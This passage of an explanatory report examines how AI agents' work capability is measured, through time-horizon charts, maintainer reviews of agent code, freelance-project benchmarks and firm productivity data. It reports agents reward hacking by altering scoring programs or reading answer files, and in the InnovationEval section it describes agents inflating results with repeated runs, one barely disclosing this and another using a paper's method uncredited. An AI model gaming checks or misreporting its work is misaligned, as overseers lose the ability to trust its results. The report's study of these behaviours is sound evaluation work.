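Records of real work provide another check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents completing much shorter tasks than METR's chart and the forecasts based on it suggest, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures imply a 50% horizon of only a few hours, while METR's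 tests at the time put the best models' horizon at about a work week.

The organizations may be counting different people's time, which could explain part of this gap. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who already know the company's code, then at the contractors' ratios, work that takes them two to four hours would take a newcomer 10 to 72 hours, a range that includes a work week. The ratios are too uncertain to show that this explains the gap, and OpenAI's tasks probably also have less precise instructions and less clear success criteria.

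OpenAI's figures give less support to the claim that growth is slower in real work. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on the shorter tasks and from 13% to 35% on the longer ones. If β stays at 1, the horizon grew by a factor of about 2.9 based on the shorter tasks, or 3.6 based on the longer ones, in seven months. It therefore doubled every four to five months, close to METR's own recent trend. Naam's comparison uses the 80% horizon, which can grow more slowly if success rates improve mainly on long tasks.

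### Few long tasks and a fitted curve

To estimate a model's horizon, researchers need some tasks it can complete and some it can't. As models improve, fewer tasks are too hard for them. Lee reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little evidence of its limit. David Rein of METR publicly called the measurement "extremely noisy".

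METR (2026) had already tried to address this in January by enlarging the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take at least eight hours. This seems to have made the estimates for slightly weaker models much more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an estimate of four hours and 49 minutes on the old set, with an upper limit above 20 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 4.9 hours on the new set, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

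METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If the estimates are twice as long as the true times, time horizons in that range will also be about twice as long as they should be. The confidence interval may not reflect this error, because it would affect most of the long tasks in the same direction instead of varying randomly among them.

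The fitted curve can magnify small errors. If an agent's real success rate at its estimated 50% horizon is 60%, a β of 1 makes its true horizon 1.5 times the estimate. Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons on the old set, 289 and 27 minutes, imply a flatter curve, with a β of about 0.6. At that β, the same gap in success rate would make the true horizon twice the estimate. Mistakes in fitting can also affect the results, and METR corrected one in March 2026 that had affected its published values.

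METR's main response is that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon value. If the set contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model that can attempt them gets a longer horizon, but the growth from one model to the next changes less. METR also compared several curves for the growth over time and found that an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

Errors in human task times can distort the trend if they differ between easy and hard tasks. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from open-source projects, using annotators' estimates of how long each issue would take a human. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same year. The annotators had underestimated how long the easiest issues take, which made weaker models' horizons too short and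 later growth look faster than it was.

### Why 50%

Critics object that a 50% horizon overstates how much work an agent can take over, because few employers would trust someone who fails half the time. Metavert considers the 80% horizon more useful for deciding what to delegate without review.

METR replies that horizons at higher success rates are much harder to measure. On the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 99% horizon is about 36 seconds (60 minutes ÷ 99). Measuring it would require many very short tasks with almost no mistakes. If one task in 50 has a faulty scoring program that rejects correct work, even a perfect agent cannot reach 99%.

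METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because in the original paper the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days, respectively. Individual models can deviate considerably. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the old task set was about five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its 80% horizon was less than twice as long. For someone who needed a mostly reliable agent, there was far less progress between the two models than the main chart showed.

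### METR's update of November 2026

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The new tests include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original paper's rate.

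In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used the longer trend to predict when a model would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and their central estimate was late 2029. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to a working month in only about seven months. This estimate assumes that the recent trend continues and that the tasks resemble the work in question.

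METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are relevant to AI research, which requires deciding what to test and which arguments to believe. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the report, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought much more work was needed.

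These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning has improved agents most where a program can check the answer, but they do not establish the cause, since tasks that a program cannot check may also be harder. The agents' total failure at designing evaluations would be more informative if we knew what share of human designs the same staff would find useful.

Capability is getting harder to measure partly because timing people on long tasks is expensive. Kwa and colleagues value a software engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, so timing one person on a 40-hour task costs over $5,700. In HCAST, about 38% of attempts failed or had to be thrown out. With the same failure rate, and if failed attempts take just as long, three usable times would cost around $28,000 per task. Researchers can save money by estimating how long a task takes people, but then the time horizon depends on their guesses.

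Longer tasks are also harder to score. Kwa and colleagues expected that realistic long tasks would often need human graders, because a program cannot easily recognize every acceptable solution. Human graders are slower and may disagree. If METR keeps only long tasks that a program can score, it can test more models, but the results are weaker evidence about work that requires judgement.

### How to score cheating

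Even when a program does the scoring, people have to decide which results to accept. An agent may find the expected answer in a file it was not supposed to read, or change the scoring program so that any answer passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, which several people then review to decide whether to change the score.

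In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

A simpler invented case shows how the same data can produce such different results. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 40 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if the researchers count cheating as failure, 50% if they discard those attempts, and 70% if they accept the scores. If β is 1, the corresponding horizons are about 17, 40 and 93 hours. A flatter curve would spread them further apart.

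Counting the four attempts in which the agent cheated as successes measures how well it can satisfy the scoring program, which may have little to do with the work. Discarding them assumes that the agent would have succeeded in half of them without cheating, the same rate as in its honest attempts. That is too generous if it cheats mainly when it cannot find a real solution. Counting them as failures is most relevant to someone who wants the work done, since a cheated result is useless to them. But it can understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved the task if the shortcut had not been available.

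### Errors in both directions

Other human choices in an evaluation can also raise or lower the result. If researchers give an agent poor tools or too small a budget, it will fail at tasks it could otherwise complete. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of engineering time on each of two models and used the same scaffolds for the rest, with at most minor changes. They therefore describe their results as a reasonable lower bound.

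More than 80% of the successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged for the same task. An agent that made several attempts at each task and submitted the best one could have completed more tasks and still cost less than an expert.

Leaked answers can inflate an agent's score. If a company trains a model on text that includes a task's solution, the model may reproduce that solution without being able to solve a similar task. For this reason, METR publishes only a small share of its tasks. When it tests an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, it looks for a hosting company that does not keep the data. An agent can also get an inflated score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, if reviewers miss the cheating.

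These errors may not cancel out. More effort on tools and prompts can reveal real ability, but a more persistent agent with a larger budget also has more chances to find a flaw in the scoring program. A higher score after better elicitation is therefore good evidence of greater competence only if the researchers check how the agent got it.

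## Agents' unaided work held to a professional standard

A scoring program can check that code works, but the people who maintain a project also want code that is documented, tested and easy to change. To test whether an agent's work meets these standards, researchers can still have the agent work alone but ask people to judge the result.

### Eighteen issues from METR's first trial

METR tested an agent this way in August 2025 on the 18 issues from the earlier worked example. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, which has eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, which has 100,000. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue and had written tests for their solutions. METR restored each repository to its state before the maintainer's change and installed the software the agent would need. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then tried to resolve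 the issue without seeing the maintainer's tests.

The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then picked one run per task at random and read the code, accepting it only if a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work. They reviewed 15 submissions, and none met that standard.

| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
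|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these problems, and three submissions had all five. Four submissions passed the tests, but one of them still had a fault in its core function. In other respects, the submissions that passed were not clearly better than those that failed.

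For one issue, the agent had to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting characters such as the family emoji, which looks like one character but consists of several joined together. The maintainer's version counts the characters and then copies the ones it needs. The agent's version first checks that each argument has the right type, then uses an extra function the agent wrote to list every boundary between characters. The maintainer's 26 tests use only valid arguments and mainly compare the returned text with the right answer, so they cannot detect either difference. They also cannot show whether the agent documented its function or wrote tests for it.

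METR estimated that the agent's submissions would take an average of 42 minutes to repair. The four that passed would take an average of 26 minutes, and each would need at least 15. Since the original work took 78 minutes on average, the agent had done a useful part of the job on some tasks, although it produced no acceptable work.

Fifteen submissions are too few to show that the agent would never succeed. An agent with an 18% chance of success on each task would still fail all 15 about one time in 20. The reviewers were METR's own researchers, and they knew that an AI had written the code.

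Both repositories are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors, and need stricter standards than many software projects. METR spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions and used a simple scaffold. Giving the agent examples of each project's conventions might have prevented many of the formatting and documentation problems. On the other hand, METR chose issues for which maintainers had written many tests, and these are probably more clearly defined than most.

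### Maintainers' decisions on 296 pull requests

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which actual maintainers judged the code. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 open-source issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. To check whether the tests reject good code, METR added 31 that had failed, and found only one such case among 27 issues.

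The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They could not run their usual automatic checks. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Maintainers sometimes reject good code, and they disagree about what counts as good. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's code, its corrected score is 50%.

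Across the five models, agents passed the tests on about 56% of tasks (265 of 475). Maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower before the correction and 24 points lower after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code that passes the tests, even after the correction.

The standard error does not include uncertainty about the 68%, which comes from only 47 changes. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be from about 55% to 81%. The corrected gap would then be roughly 18 to 30 points, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate.

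Small matters of taste do not explain the gap either. Maintainers rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, which suggests that they rejected many over details. METR therefore tried a more lenient standard that accepted any change rated at least 80% of the way there. The agents' scores were still only about half their scores on the automatic tests.

Some of the rejected code did not fix the issue or broke something else, and some worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The acceptance rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. A score that counts only mergeable work does not show that kind of progress.

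### One attempt and no feedback

The gap does not show that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and METR explicitly says that it does not claim this. Each agent submitted its code once and never received the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the work. The human-written changes in the comparison were the versions that projects had finally merged, so METR was comparing an agent's first submission with a person's finished one.

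METR thinks that better prompts and elicitation could probably fix many of the remaining problems. A maintainer might need only a minute to point out that a function ignores the project's naming rules, and the agent might then correct it without further help, though it might also introduce a new error. METR suggests comparing how long people and agents take to produce a finished change, including revisions. Until someone makes that comparison, the study is good evidence that test scores overstate how much of an agent's first submission people can use unchanged, but weak evidence about what the agent could achieve after a review.

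The study is also weak evidence about whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. Corrected acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance seemed to rise faster than test scores.

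The two METR studies conflict less than they appear to. None of the four submissions that passed the tests in the earlier study was mergeable, but if half of such code were acceptable, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16. The earlier study's tasks also left far more room for problems, because the human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

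Newer models may do better by a similar standard. Cognition, which makes coding agents, built the FrontierCode benchmark because code could pass existing tests and still not survive in a real codebase. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest part, compared with about 10% for the previous Opus model. The result suggests that code quality can improve quickly, although Anthropic sells both models, Cognition is its customer, and the benchmark is a different test from the maintainers' review.

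### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index applies a professional standard to many kinds of work besides software. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs built it from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

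When the index came out in October 2025, a panel of 40 people judged the agents' work, and the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By July 2026, the best result was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 16.1% for Fable 5 from the same update. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, so 15.8% would be 38 projects, with a sampling error of about plus or minus five percentage points.

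Better models account for only part of the increase. For the July results, the researchers used stronger scaffolds and gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a graphics processor where necessary. They also added a second agent that criticized the work as a demanding client might. The first agent revised the work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The only feedback came from this AI critic, and the human evaluators saw only the final version.

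The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of progress in the models themselves, since both used the same kind of scaffold. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8. The researchers gave Fable 5 more because it costs more per token, so its budget may have paid for less than three times as much work.

The researchers also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI agent. They adjusted its standard until it gave four earlier models about the same combined score as people had, 3.3%. On newer models, it was far too generous:

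| Model | Human evaluators | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it may be useful for tracking progress. But judging a project often requires opening the files in professional software, which agents do poorly. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would miss the flawed model.

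The results do not fit the idea of a time horizon. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, and may have done slightly better. Some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, were too hard for them, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take people hours. Agents succeeded so rarely that a moderate effect of length would be hard to detect, but a time horizon is useful only if success falls clearly as tasks get longer.

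OpenAI's GDPval, described earlier, shows how much results depend on the tasks chosen. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that GDPval's graders, who did not know which work was the AI's, rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professionals' on 47.6% of 220 tasks. Only a month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. GDPval's tasks mostly produce documents, slides and spreadsheets, whereas many of the index's freelance projects require 3D models, video or sound.

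Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that the models did well on office tasks that supplied all the context and requirements. They seemed to do worse in occupations that depend on relationships built over time or on working out what a client really wants.

### Tasks from one organization

A research organization can judge an agent by the standards it already uses for its own staff. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, began with the work of one senior researcher, Anson Ho. In February 2026, he tested AI on his own tasks and counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result. The AI completed none of them. For example, *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an article that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from data Ho had supplied. The article looked reasonable at first, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that he would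 rather have rewritten it from scratch. He thought that even with two rounds of comments from colleagues, AI had a 5% chance of managing this task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

Epoch then expanded the test to other regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The agents must gather context and use tools, as employees do. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the points on Epoch's grading rubrics. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

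When a research plan scores 65%, the missing points might be for a few citations that take ten minutes to add, or for a flaw in the main comparison that requires a new plan. The score therefore does not mean that someone at Epoch could finish the work in 35% of the usual time.

OpenAI's own result for GPT-6.2 Astra sounds more favourable, but it includes partial credit. When the model launched in November, the company said it had scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). One model can earn more partial credit than another even if an employer would accept neither model's work.

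In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. From a single prompt, it turned a small keyboard with a few lit keys into a game console with six games. Mollick chose the challenges and judged the results himself. His request also let the model choose games that suited the keyboard. An organization usually needs one particular thing, and an agent that is very good at producing something impressive can still fail to produce it.

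### Research projects

Epoch's InnovationEval tests whether agents can carry out a whole machine learning research project. Owen and Bye (2026) describe its early results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The agents could run many experiments and revise their ideas, but they had no internet access and nobody advised them. The standard was the improvement achieved in a recent paper that neither model had seen, whose method has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

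On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method made training much slower. Comparing the methods after similar training time and excluding improvements that broke the rules lowers that figure to 15%, which Sol apparently achieved by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Epoch's researchers had to inspect the experiments to discover this, because both agents had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and using the best scores. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

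Later models did not match the paper's result even though the paper was probably in their training data, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but gave up after several unsuccessful experiments.

This is a demanding standard because researchers publish methods that worked. A fairer test of whether agents could replace a researcher would compare them with human teams that had the same starting point and budget, many of which might also have found nothing. The result, which concerns only one paper, shows that these agents did not match a successful research project, but not how far they were from an average one.

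In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues used a different standard, the judgement of researchers who had already studied the same question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains that they asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to produce a paper on each set of questions. The researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and clearly rejected both.

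The research team spent more than a hundred hours studying the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also used less than half of their budget for model use, although their instructions encouraged them to spend it.

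AI reviewing tools gave the agents feedback that included many of the objections human reviewers later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments. This is some evidence that feedback alone would not have fixed their work, although an experienced researcher's advice might have been more specific or persuasive.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on that question, while the agents had six days. Unlike METR's maintainers, they reviewed no human-written papers for comparison, so we cannot tell how often they would have rejected human work. Because the study covers only two papers, it is more useful for showing how agents fail than for estimating how often they fail.

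Agents do much better when researchers give them a fixed problem and a clear measure of success. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. This separates the model's experimental judgement from its programming ability. The standard for each of the eight tasks is the best attempt among at least two human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

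A large saving in computing can correspond to a small difference in results. For example, if doubling the computing always raised the score by two points, a researcher who scored 2.4 points higher with the same computing would be 2.3 times as efficient (2^(2.4/2) ≈ 2.3). Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, while their final performance doubled only about every 15 months.

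This result is compatible with the failures in the two other studies. TasteVal supplies the problem and a working programmer, and the model only has to improve a known measure, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would count as a good answer and when to abandon an idea.

### Why unaided failure is compatible with large uplift

An agent that never produces acceptable work can still save time if a person can fix its work quickly. The saving can be large when the person can keep the good parts and redo only the rest.

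Suppose that a project has eight parts, each of which takes a person an hour. An agent does each part acceptably 80% of the time, and its failures are independent. It then completes the whole project acceptably only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), a rate similar to Fable 5's on the Remote Labor Index. Suppose also that prompting, waiting and reviewing take 12 minutes per part, or 1.6 hours in total. How much time the person saves depends on how they use the agent's work:

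| Way of working | Calculation | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8 × 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Accept or discard the whole project | 1.6 + 0.83 × 8 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Keep the good parts and redo the others | 1.6 + 0.2 × 8 hours | 3.2 hours |

The same agent slows down the person who accepts or discards whole projects but makes the other person two and a half times as fast. An evaluation that scores only complete projects would give the agent a score of 17% in both cases.

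The saving is large only if the parts are separable. If a mistake in the first part spoils everything built on it, the person cannot keep the other seven. Becker warns that the person may also have to study the agent's work before doing the remaining parts.

Uplift is also possible when an agent can do only some of the tasks in a job. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* gives the example of a professor, who teaches, does research, supports students and writes reports. Mollick, its author and a professor himself, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an economics paper and its data, and it reproduced the findings, which would have taken him many hours. He spot-checked the results and had another model repeat the work. The agent saved him time, though it could not do the rest of his job.

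Jones reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expects people working with AI to do better than either alone at first, but believes it will "eventually be more efficient to use AIs alone". That initial advantage is not guaranteed, since people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone in the meta-analysis described earlier.

How useful an agent's work is depends heavily on how easily people can find its mistakes. In the eight-part example, the saving disappears if prompting, waiting and reviewing take 48 minutes per part instead of 12. A missing page of documentation is obvious, but finding out that GPT-5.5's picture did not show its 3D model required opening the model. In InnovationEval, someone who trusted Fable 5's write-up would have concluded that its method worked.

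## Records from firms and surveys of users

When a developer uses an agent at work, a colleague often finds the agent's mistakes. A trial that times individual developers may leave out the colleague's effort, and a test of the agent alone leaves out all human effort. Records of ordinary work can include the colleague's effort because many companies track changes to their code from the first edit to the release.

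These records also cover far more people than most trials, and the people in them use current tools. Nobody has to work without AI or decide which tasks to submit, which were the main sources of bias in METR's second trial. But the records lack random assignment and fixed tasks. Companies and developers choose when to adopt AI, and early adopters may have been growing faster anyway. AI may also change what people work on, so the tasks they finish before and after adopting it may not be comparable.

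Difference-in-differences is a common way to deal with the first problem. It takes the change in output at firms that adopted AI and subtracts the change over the same period at similar firms that did not. If weekly output rises from 100 tasks to 130 at the adopters and from 100 to 110 at the other firms, the estimated effect is 20 tasks a week. This assumes that output would have grown by the same amount in both groups if neither had adopted AI.

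### More code but little more finished work

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied this method to 718 firms. Their data came from Jellyfish, which makes software for monitoring engineering teams, and included about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, such as code changes, progress on assigned tasks and calendar meetings. The firms adopted AI at different times, so those that had not yet adopted it serve as a comparison for those that had. Chen and Stratton argue that a firm's adoption date depends heavily on how long it spends on security checks, legal approval and small pilots, which probably has little to do with how fast the firm was growing.

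They estimated the effects of AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, separately from those of agents:

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | Small and not significant | Small and not significant |

All three effects of agents on coding are statistically significant, but only the effect on commits is significant for assistants. For agents, Chen and Stratton's estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished tasks, meaning those whose code is in use.

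The gap is smaller than a comparison of 30% with 12% suggests. The 12% is the highest increase compatible with the data, while the 30% is a central estimate for lines of code, which can rise just because agents write longer code. But the estimated increases in commits and pull requests are also well above 12%.

Alternatively, firms may have finished the same number of tasks but made each one larger. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no change in the average predicted time. This check would miss improvements that don't affect the predicted time, such as more careful testing of the same feature.

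Firms could also have produced the same output with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but their estimate for engineers rules out only declines larger than 13.8%. If engineering staff had fallen by that much while output stayed the same, output per engineer would have risen by 16% (1 ÷ 0.862). Some of the missing gain could therefore have taken the form of smaller staffs, although there is no evidence of this in the data.

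Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is good evidence that review became more of a burden, but weaker evidence that only review limited output, since the number of finished tasks also depends on how many tasks managers plan.

### Who pays for review

Extra review time is easy to miss because it falls on colleagues rather than on the programmer who saves time by using AI. Suppose that without AI, a code change takes its author 100 minutes and a reviewer 20. With AI, the author needs 85 minutes, including revisions, but the reviewer needs 35 because the code is longer and less familiar to both of them. A trial that times only the author would find a saving of 15%, even though the team spends 120 minutes in both cases.

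METR's first developer trial counted the time developers spent revising their code after a review, but not the reviewer's time. The 19% slowdown could therefore understate the total time added by using AI, if AI also made the code harder to review. Autonomous-agent evaluations with automatic scoring have no reviewer. METR's study with maintainers did have people review the agents' code, but it measured whether they accepted the code, not how much time they spent reviewing it.

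Review can also limit how much a team finishes. If a team can review 20 changes a week and AI increases the number the team writes from 20 to 26, the team still finishes 20, and the review queue grows by six each week. The team can respond by having people write less and review more, which uses up some of the time AI saved. It could also let AI do some of the reviewing, at the risk of missing more errors.

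### Code written and software released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap among individual developers. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers, and distinguished three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as someone types, interactive agents edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task without supervision.

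Many developers who seem not to use AI may use it privately, which would make them a poor comparison group. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Developers also tend to try a new tool when they are already coding a lot, so the researchers required each pair to have been similarly active on the adoption date and over the previous 12 weeks. As a further check, they applied the same method to coding tools that do not use AI.

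For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, they estimated the following output relative to having none:

| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Accounts of the study give different numbers because some report this combined effect and others report the effect of one generation. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* gives the combined figures, with coding activity up by as much as 180% (the 2.8 times for commits) and releases up by 30%. The paper also reports that interactive agents alone increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, and that autocomplete alone increased releases by 10%. The two release figures are compatible with the combined one,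 since 1.10 × 1.20 is about 1.3. Comparing the 180% for commits with the 20% for releases would mix the two kinds of estimate and overstate the gap.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human work. The benefit of extra code depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra code would be worthless without more review. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to that extreme.

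A simplified version with one stage shows what this implies. Let A be the amount of code and H the human work of reviewing and releasing it, with both equal to 1 before AI. If the two have equal weight, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25 = −3), and the equal weights are only for illustration. If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and increasing it to 2.8 times raises output by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. More human capacity for review, or code that needs less review, would help much more than more code.

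Chen and Stratton's estimates for coding are much smaller. They suggest their figures are lower than some others because they measured the effect of a firm adopting AI, so their average includes employees who hardly used it. The developers in the GitHub study had all started using a tool themselves. Much of their work was also in public projects, which may have fewer restrictions than company code. In both studies, coding grew more than finished output, which matters more here than the size of either coding estimate.

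More software releases would be worth little if nobody used the software. Demirer and colleagues studied Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, though it had changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The study also excludes software that companies build for internal use, where finding users is less of a problem.

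### Projects that already used AI

The estimated effect of an agent also depends on what people used before. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) compared open-source projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool with projects whose developers had already used AI code editors such as Cursor. They dated each project's adoption of agents to the month of its first agent-written pull request, and used difference-in-differences with matched projects that had a similar history of AI use.

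| Measure | Agent as first AI tool | AI editor used earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with agents | 401 | 117 |
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

The estimates for projects with earlier AI use are imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% interval for commits from 14% fewer to 23% more, so a moderate gain is possible. The difference between the two groups is still about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

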